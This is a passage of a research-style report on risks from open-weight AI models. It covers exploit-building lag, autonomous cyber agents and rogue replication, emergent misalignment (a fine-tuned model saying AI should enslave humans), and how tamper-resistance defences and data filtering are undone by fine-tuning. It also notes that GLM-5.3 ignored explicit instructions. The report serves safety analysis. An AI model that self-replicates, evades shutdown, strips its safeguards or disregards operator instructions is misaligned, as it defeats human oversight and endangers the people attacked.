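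Task length may explain part of the disagreement. Open-weight models come closest to closed ones on short, well-defined problems and fall further behind when they have to sustain an attack. Defenders should therefore plan on the shorter lag if an operator can break an attack into pieces and supervise each one.

Defenders no longer have a head start in exploit-building at the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai released its own model's weights in late August, so the head start lasted less than five months, even with Z.ai's two-week delay for safety work.

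Another problem with treating the lag as a head start is that CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' outer safeguards turned off, to measure the models' full ability. The public can't use them that way. For a harmful operator, an open-weight model may already be ahead of the closed models that would actually help.

A single release could also shrink the window without warning. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) expected the weights of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released in early November. Early benchmark results led them to think it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

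### What the simulations leave out

In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts inside the network. The ranges have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent can try one noisy method after another and use up only tokens, whereas on a well-run network the first noisy method might get it thrown out. The ranges also contain vulnerabilities by design, so an agent that keeps looking will find something. A good score on a range is therefore better evidence of how an agent would do against poorly defended targets than against well-defended ones.

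One feature of AISI's tests probably makes open-weight models look weaker than they are. The testers didn't tune their setup to get the best performance from each model, but an operator who used the same model for months would have good reason to.

Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on real software. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive it, and a careful reader can work out the flaw from that code. Using only such public information, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could copy a file from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. This worked against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attack on each version took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing.

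The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with few resources, but they spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including experiments and a realistic test environment. Few unsophisticated hackers have that much money or the patience to spend it this way. Once somebody has done the work, though, repeating it is cheap. Similar attacks on Chrome cost about the same and failed. The successful attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that the public didn't know about. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

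An exploit is only part of an attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a criminal would have to put such a web page online and get Firefox users to visit it. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new harm. After a run of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks in October, Lambert mostly kept to the argument, but with less confidence.

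The worst predictions about models like Mythos Preview haven't come true, but one or two months is a short time for criminals to learn to use a new model, and private operations rarely leave public evidence.

### Could an agent carry on without its operator?

In all of these tests, people chose the target, paid for the computing and restarted the agent if it crashed. An operator who gives an agent a destructive goal may want it to carry on without that help. Investigators also have more chances to identify a person who keeps returning to pay for servers or repair them.

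Some researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It would operate at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. To keep running without human help, it would also have to maintain its own servers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid discovery, and adapt as defenders responded.

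A forecast from March 2026 suggested 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents become feasible. The forecasters extended two trends in which the length of the software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and the length of the hacking tasks about every eight. The forecasters called this a naive extrapolation, since the trends might not hold and the tests might not resemble a real campaign.

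The date comes from a rough calculation. Suppose the best agents of mid-2026 could reliably complete an attack that takes an expert 20 hours. A working month is about 160 hours, or three doublings of that length. At eight months per doubling, the best agents could reliably complete an attack that takes an expert a month by mid-2028. Open-weight agents would follow about 4 to 7 months later if the lag stayed the same.

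Two results since March suggest that the forecast may be too late. The April models were a larger jump than AISI was used to, and an open-weight model caught up with one of them at building exploits within five months. But the definition requires success against well-defended networks. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through an attack on an undefended one, and GLM-5.3 failed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Neither result comes close to the months of independent work that the definition also requires.

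Other researchers have studied whether an agent could keep itself running and multiply. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, published an analysis of what it calls rogue replication, in which agents earn or steal money, rent computing power, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to the number of such agents growing very large. This does not mean that it will happen, because an agent could still fail at any of a long series of ordinary difficulties.

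In 2025, AISI built RepliBench to test the separate skills an agent needs to replicate itself. It has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, copying the model onto new machines, and staying on those machines. When given ten attempts, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Agents could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights that had only simple protection, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a minimum for current agents.

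A willing operator makes several of the tasks easier. An agent can download the weights of an open-weight model, so it doesn't have to steal them. The operator can also pass the identity checks, open the accounts and give the agent some money before releasing it. This removes some of the obstacles that RepliBench's agents failed to overcome, although accounts in a real person's name are easier to trace.

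The remaining problem is keeping the agents running. GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware, and CAISI ran it on rented data-centre chips. An agent built on a model like that needs a large machine that somebody owns, powers and pays for, so it can't run unnoticed on an old office computer. Smaller models can run almost anywhere, but they would be worse at everything else the agent has to do. BOSSAI's operator had trouble keeping his agents running even while looking after them himself.

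The agent would also need an income, and attacks using agents have a poor record of making money. The database extortionist may have asked for payment to an address copied from software documentation, and the amateur who broke into 14 companies with Claude and Codex apparently earned nothing. An agent can make many such mistakes while its operator pays the bills, but if it has to pay them itself, a few bad weeks could leave it without the money to keep running.

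On this evidence, an agent running on an open-weight model could probably keep going without its operator for as long as its money and servers last. Nobody has shown an agent replacing both for months while people tried to stop it. But even an agent that can't do so could attack many targets before its prepaid server time ran out.

### Training that spreads

Training a model to write insecure code can also make it malicious on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues described this in February 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen for the purpose, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans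 and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

The insecure code alone didn't cause this. A model trained on conversations in which the user asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class stayed normal. One explanation is that the first model learned to act like an assistant that would secretly sabotage someone's program, and that such an assistant would also support enslaving people.

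Later work made the effect stronger and the models more coherent. An expanded version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. In June 2025 another group, led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, trained models on examples such as bad medical advice. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent in 99% of answers, compared with 67% for the earlier insecure-code models. The group also produced the effect in very small models, so an operator with little hardware could encounter it too. That same month, OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect.

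A malicious model isn't necessarily obedient. Betley's team compared the insecure-code model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model suggested terrible things unprompted but still refused most of the harmful requests it received. The compliant model accepted far more of them and rarely showed malice unprompted, so it would be much more useful to someone who wants to rob a bank's customers.

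Small lapses also add up over a long attack. If an agent does something its operator wouldn't want at just 2% of steps, nearly half of 32-step attacks will contain at least one such action, which might be trivial or might warn the target. Even without malicious fine-tuning, GLM-5.3 ignored some of its instructions, repeatedly reproducing code from memory after Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

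An unreliable agent is a poor tool for fraud or spying, where the operator needs particular data and wants to avoid attention. It may be good enough for someone who only wants destruction, because that person cares less about which harm the agent does. However, the published experiments mostly measured answers to questions, and a model whose answers sometimes include a wish to rule humanity won't necessarily work toward that goal through weeks of tedious tasks. ChaosGPT was explicitly given that goal and kept working toward it, but it produced only two tweets.

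## Can refusals be built into a model so that its operator cannot remove them?

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge and skills in place and teaches it when not to use them, so an operator who holds the weights has little to undo. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, broke the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken refusals.

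Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Some of these slow an operator down, at least in small models. None has yet withstood thorough testing by outsiders without the model losing much of its ability.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses before anyone tampers with it

In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Even with the most effective jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

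CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 as an agent on ten of ExploitBench's exploit-building tasks, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. Such tasks don't mention a crime, so an operator who doesn't say what the exploit is for may not need to remove any refusals.

CAISI calls these results a lower bound because it tried to misuse the model only through prompts and did not test copies with the safeguards removed. An operator with its own copy of the weights can get at least as much help as CAISI did. If that operator also removes the refusals, the 30 openly malicious requests should become about as easy as the ten exploit tasks.

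### Practising against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, in which the developer attacks its own model during training. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard, even a weak one. It then fine-tunes the model to undo that safeguard over 64 steps, each of which is a small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. The developer measures how harmful the attacked version has become and calculates an adjustment that would make it less harmful. It applies that adjustment to the original weights, discards the attacked version and starts again with another simulated attack.

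On its own, this procedure could produce a safe but useless model. Overwriting the weights with random noise would make the safeguard impossible to remove, since there would be no skills left to misuse. TAR therefore has a second term that preserves ordinary abilities. The developer looks for the weights that minimise the sum of the two:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

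- $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them.
- $A_{\text{train}}$ is the collection of simulated attacks, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over them.
- $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss. It is low when the attacked model does little harm on $D_{\text{TR}}$, a set of examples about the dangerous subject.
- $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still predicts harmless text ($D_{\text{retain}}$) well, and when its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was before this training.
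- $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much each term counts.

The simulated attack is a training run, and computing exactly how each original weight affects its result may not be feasible. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the original weights, which makes the adjustment approximate but practical to compute.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried making the attacker's training error as large as possible, but this disrupted the attacker's training for only the first few steps. They did better by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about what comes next in a dangerous text. For refusals, they trained it to keep preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

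They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-weight model. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related subjects, where guessing scores 25%. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps, and averaged the results. The last column of the table shows scores on general-knowledge questions before any attack.

| Subject | No defence | Best earlier defence, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
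|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Attackers recovered very little of the dangerous knowledge, but the model's general knowledge fell by about 11 percentage points on average. A developer competing for users would hesitate to accept that loss.

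TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one, a difference an operator would hardly notice. Even before any attack, the TAR model was worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 to the ordinary model's 8.1.

TAR's protection was uneven against attacks that differed from those used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that a developer can patch such gaps individually, but has to find them before releasing the weights.

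### Making the model ruin itself

Wang and colleagues accept that an operator will fine-tune the model, and try to make the result useless. Their method, SEAM, relies on gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. In an ordinary model, the gradients for harmful and harmless examples are hard to tell apart, so the model can learn to comply with harmful requests without losing its other skills. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that fine-tuning it to give harmful answers should also reduce its general competence.

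The developer minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{sd}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \cos\big(g_a(\theta),\, g_b(\theta)\big)$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ is the gradient on harmless ones. The cosine measures how closely they align, and is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions. The first term, $L_{\text{ul}}$, makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in the process. $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse, and without it the model performed close to random guessing even before any attack. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

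On Llama-2-7B, SEAM reduced average general ability by less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the SEAM model and an ordinary one on kinds of harm that SEAM's training hadn't covered. The ordinary model's harmfulness score rose from 5% to nearly 80%, with almost no change in general ability. The SEAM model's harmfulness score was zero after the three strongest attacks, and the strongest cut its general ability from about 51% to 27%. The mildest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7% and left most of the model's ability intact, which narrowly meets the team's definition of a compromised model (harmfulness above 10% and general ability above 30%).

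The experiments covered models with three to eight billion weights. Wang and colleagues say that very large models remain untested, as do attacks designed to gain one harmful skill while preserving the rest. An operator who triggers the trap also loses only one training run, because they ruin a copy of the model and still have the original download.

TAR and SEAM both assume that the operator will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found both vulnerable to simpler methods that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because someone running a private copy may be able to get what they want more easily without changing the weights.

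### Nine kinds of tampering on 21 models

Defences are hard to compare when each team tests its own defence with its own attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate a well-meaning user who accidentally weakens the safeguards. Most of the others are forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

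The team made 40 attempts with different settings for each pairing of a model and a kind of tampering, about 7,500 in all. It then kept the most harmful result for each pairing, as a determined operator would.

An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This excluded models that would agree to harmful requests but were no longer capable enough to carry them out. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% originally.

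A grader scores the harmfulness of each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A refusal gets 0. An average of 0.74 doesn't mean that 74% of requests succeeded, because some answers comply but are vague.

The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B with defences added by other researchers, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before tampering the TAR model got only 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some came from ignoring the required answer format.

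Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, in case the published versions were unrepresentative. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, and attackers could still make those models harmful.

The leading open-weight models are far larger than any of these. In preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, the team reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. The copy of DeepSeek that an intruder put on Prime Intellect's servers also suggests this, since it refused almost nothing and had lost no measurable ability. But as far as anyone has reported, DeepSeek had only ordinary refusal training. No one has shown how well a frontier-sized model with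 a purpose-built tamper defence would resist tampering.

TamperBench is also a question-answering test. A model that writes a detailed reply to a harmful request may still be a poor agent, and MMLU-Pro would not reveal a loss of skill at long tasks. The scores show that operators can remove refusals from models of this size with few resources, but they give little indication of how dangerous the resulting agents would be.

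### Thousands of steps, or hundreds

Designers of defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review by Casper and colleagues found that the best of the same defences last several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Casper and colleagues write that many fail within dozens of steps, and that those that last longer tend to weaken the model's general knowledge and fluency.

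Most of this gap probably comes from who chooses the attack. Designers test a defence against a fixed attack, often similar to the one used in training, while outsiders can try different ones. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of TAR and another defence in which changes as small as a different random seed overturned the original conclusions. A defence that survives one 5,000-step attack may therefore still fail when an operator uses a different one.

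### Why the protection wears off

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if an operator uses the same attack and keeps going. The developer acts only once, before release, and after that the operator can continue the attack for as long as they want.

They examined 15 defences and found that all of them assume the attacker is limited in some way. Some keep the model safe only while its weights or internal activity stay within a certain distance of where they were at release. Others scramble the model's internal representation of harmful material as it exists at release. TAR and similar methods prepare the model for a simulated attack of limited length. SEAM and similar methods train the model so that its harmful skills are linked to its general skills, but an operator may be able to break that link with further training. Once the weights are public, nothing forces an operator to keep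 the model within any of these limits.

To test this, the team applied six of the defences to four models with seven or eight billion weights each. It fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, measuring harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training. It did this at three training speeds, for 72 runs in total.

In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it began. On the same kind of 0 to 1 scale, the average rise was 0.372, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The defences helped least on Llama-3.1-8B. At the highest training speed, its six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In one case, a defence called Vaccine had reduced Llama-2's general ability, and the harmful fine-tuning raised it from 45% to 54%.

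The outcomes behind the 72 out of 72 figure varied. On one model, Zephyr, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But that version of Zephyr started with a general ability of about 43%, compared with 66% for the undefended model, so an operator would have had little reason to want it. In other runs, the operator got a model that was harmful but less capable. Qwen3-8B defended with VAA lost almost half its general ability as it became more harmful, which is roughly what a self-destructing defence is supposed to achieve.

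The six defences did not include TAR or SEAM, although some were built on similar principles. Each run used a single random seed. Stopping after three passes through the data was also arbitrary, so VAA might have failed on Zephyr if the team had continued. Even so, these results are a good reason to distrust any defence tested at only one length of attack. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) offers a tool that tracks a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

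### Preparing for longer attacks

If short simulated attacks give short-lived protection, the developer can simulate longer ones. But this takes a lot of computation with TAR, which runs a new simulated attack for every adjustment it makes. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces the computation with a method called PATCHER. It runs one attack of 300 steps, records how far the attack moved the weights, and reuses that record for the next 1,000 adjustments before running a new attack.

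At each adjustment, the developer minimises

$$\alpha\, L(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the model's error on examples of safe responses, $\delta$ is the recorded movement, and $\alpha$ (set to one half) divides the effort between the attacked model and the released one. The developer is asking for weights that give safe answers both as they are and after the attack has shifted them.

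Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. On three sets of harmful prompts, the attacker then succeeded 18% to 27% of the time against PATCHER, compared with 39% to 59% against ordinary safety training. PATCHER took about 2.25 times as long to train as ordinary safety training, or about 1.5 times as long when the developer ran the attacks and adjustments on separate chips. The paper reports that PATCHER also works on models with four and eight billion weights.

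This is one of the better results for refusals, but the attack was fairly weak. It used four harmless examples for every harmful one, whereas Zloczower and colleagues used nine times as many examples, all of them harmful. PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and it depended on where the harmful examples came from. With one alternative source, the attacker succeeded on 71% of one set of prompts, only slightly less than the 76% success rate against ordinary safety training.

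Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but further increases helped less and less. PATCHER's theory also supports Zloczower and colleagues' objection. The more steps the real attack takes beyond the simulated one, the larger the possible error in the developer's adjustments. If a developer pays for more training so that the model withstands a longer attack, an operator can still exceed that limit by paying for more fine-tuning.

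The same paper found that TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, with the attacker succeeding at least 80% of the time on the same three sets of prompts. This comparison may be unfair to TAR, because researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. But Hossain and colleagues also found that TAR did little to protect refusals.

### Whom a delay would stop

A safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. A forum post on biological risks, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, describes the aim as a safeguard that is "not easy for an adversary with weight access to undo". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) goes further and describes methods meant to make removal about as much work as retraining the model, which for a leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a safeguard would be effectively permanent,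 because an operator who could afford to remove it could train a new model without one. Removing a safeguard from a small model with several thousand steps of fine-tuning still costs much closer to 20 cents.

Such a defence may be most helpful to people who mean no harm. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples, roughly what might happen if a company fine-tuned a model on customer messages without checking them all. After the team tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the resulting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The same defences were almost useless against full-strength fine-tuning.

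A harmful operator with little skill or hardware might also give up. Refusals pushed BOSSAI's operator onto weaker models, so even a modest obstacle can hinder someone like him, but only if he has to overcome it himself. Suppose that removing the refusals from a well-defended model cost $50,000 in computing and expert time, more than most lone criminals could afford. If one person paid that and put the result online, and 5,000 people downloaded it, the cost would come to $10 per download. People already share thousands of models online with their refusals removed.

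The value of a tamper defence therefore depends mostly on how long the first removal takes and whether the person who manages it shares the result. At present, removal doesn't take long. Shankar could use free copies of GLM-5.3 without the refusals within weeks of its release. A defence that held for another three months would have added a good deal to a preparation window of only four to seven months, but nobody has published evidence of a delay that long on a model of any size. A well-funded group that kept its stripped copy to itself could also use it before defenders knew it existed.

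The operator can also choose among models, so a defence on GLM-5.3 does little if a DeepSeek or Kimi model of similar ability lacks one. Most developers of leading open-weight models would therefore have to adopt the defence. They won't do this willingly if it lowers their models' general knowledge scores by ten points, as TAR did. SEAM reduced performance much less, and if that held for large models, developers would be easier to persuade.

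Refusals that nobody could remove would still protect only against requests that the model refuses. GLM-5.2 agreed to all ten exploit-building tasks with its safeguards intact, so making those safeguards permanent would not have stopped an operator who asked in the same way. The developer could train the model to refuse all such work, but the model would then also refuse the people who find and fix flaws. A company that runs a closed model can make exceptions for customers whose identity it has checked, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because it has no way to know who is asking.

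## Can a model be trained without the knowledge that harm requires?

A developer that can't check who is asking could filter dangerous information out of the training data and release a model that never learned it. The model may still answer a question about biological weapons, but its answer should be wrong or useless.

The ten examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals only got it to use knowledge it already had. An operator who wants to restore missing knowledge has to find the kind of text the developer took out, tell good sources from bad ones, and train the model on enough of that text.

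### Deep Ignorance

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched every training document for those terms and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 91% of the total. The rest could go to a classifier, which checked whether each document was about the dangerous subject or only shared some of its vocabulary.

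The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and threw out everything the word search caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% of the documents there. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the training computation.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. Their knowledge of biological threats was harder to measure because the usual test, WMDP-Bio, is multiple-choice, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version that never showed the options side by side. On that version, the filtered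 models did no better than chance.

However, the models were weak. The team stopped training when the unfiltered one reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, barely better than always picking the longest answer. The filter therefore blocked only a little biology knowledge, which is less impressive than blocking the much larger amount a leading model would learn.

The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien writes in a summary that the filtered models improved under this attack but still performed well below the unfiltered one.

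Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't help the filtered models answer biothreat questions. But it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts how an already trained model processes harmful text. The biothreat knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken models' weights, since Wikipedia articles on other subjects could hardly have taught it.

### Knowledge that the developer can cut out

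Filtering dangerous text out of the training data also leaves vaccine researchers with a model that lacks knowledge they need. Several teams have therefore trained models on that text but confined the resulting knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove. The developer can then publish the model without that part and offer the full model to customers it has vetted.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, do this by adding small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

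$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core that handles everything else, and the other $E_i$ are the modules for subjects such as virology or nuclear physics. Each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. During training, virology text always changes the virology module but changes the core only some of the time, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. In an open-weight release the developer has to delete the module, because an operator could simply turn it back on.

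Modules also help when the developer doesn't know which documents are dangerous. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled. A filter lets unlabelled text through, and the filtered models ended up about as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. With modules the figure was 60%, because much of the unlabelled virology text still went into the virology module. A model 60% of the way through its training still knows a fair amount about these subjects.

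In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, as much as after strict filtering of the training data and seven times as much as after a standard method for removing knowledge after training. But the model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

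Both methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a finished model instead. Many recent models contain hundreds of small networks called experts in each layer, and send each token to only a few of them. Jin and colleagues add eight new experts per layer, train the model to use them for dangerous text, and then delete them. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a Chinese model with 35 billion weights, this cut the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The model's general knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health.

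After a further 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 42.8% on WMDP-Bio, while a model treated with the standard forgetting method was back at 78.3%. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their model with the extra experts still in place, and deleting them afterwards removed much of the relearned biology. An operator would receive the model after the deletion and could train it on biology directly, which the team didn't test.

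*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text, which stands in for a dangerous subject. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover that ability as one trained with filtering alone.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

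In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved almost as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much for viral proteins. The filter was quite selective, but its effects were also easy to reverse.

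| Who tested | Weights in the model | What was missing | What it took to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | More than 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens after filtering |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens after filtering, 2.1 million with suppression |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |

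The token counts differ by a factor of thousands, partly because the teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. A model can probably make much of that improvement by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers.

Even the largest figure amounts to little money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs costs about $50. They treat that as enough to reverse the filter, but O'Brien reports that the models still hadn't caught up, so the true price is presumably somewhat higher. Fifty dollars is hundreds of times the 20 cents it cost to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but less than many people spend on AI subscriptions in a month.

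The documents needed to restore the missing knowledge may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are deliberately fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone building a truly dangerous collection would need experts to choose the material, and a person with that expertise needs the model less. Data is a much smaller obstacle for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Once anyone has restored the knowledge, they can share the result.

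### Filtering in the models people use

Leading open-weight models are far larger than those in these experiments, but it is encouraging that filtering had a greater effect in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect of both methods grew with model size, and Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights.

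Rathi and Radford also tested the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise it. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model that had never seen medical words refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't start refusing ordinary questions.

Some developers already filter harmful material out of their training data. According to OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, the company reused filters from GPT-4o for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Shilov and colleagues list Meta, Anthropic and Google as other developers that filter. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data,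 and leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

Outsiders therefore have to take most of this on trust, even though it can affect what gets released. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify publishing weights. Filtering alone is a poor justification when the missing knowledge can be restored for $80.

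### A virus and an invoice

Suppose two operators download the same filtered model. One wants to make a disease more dangerous, and the other wants to trick companies into paying false invoices.

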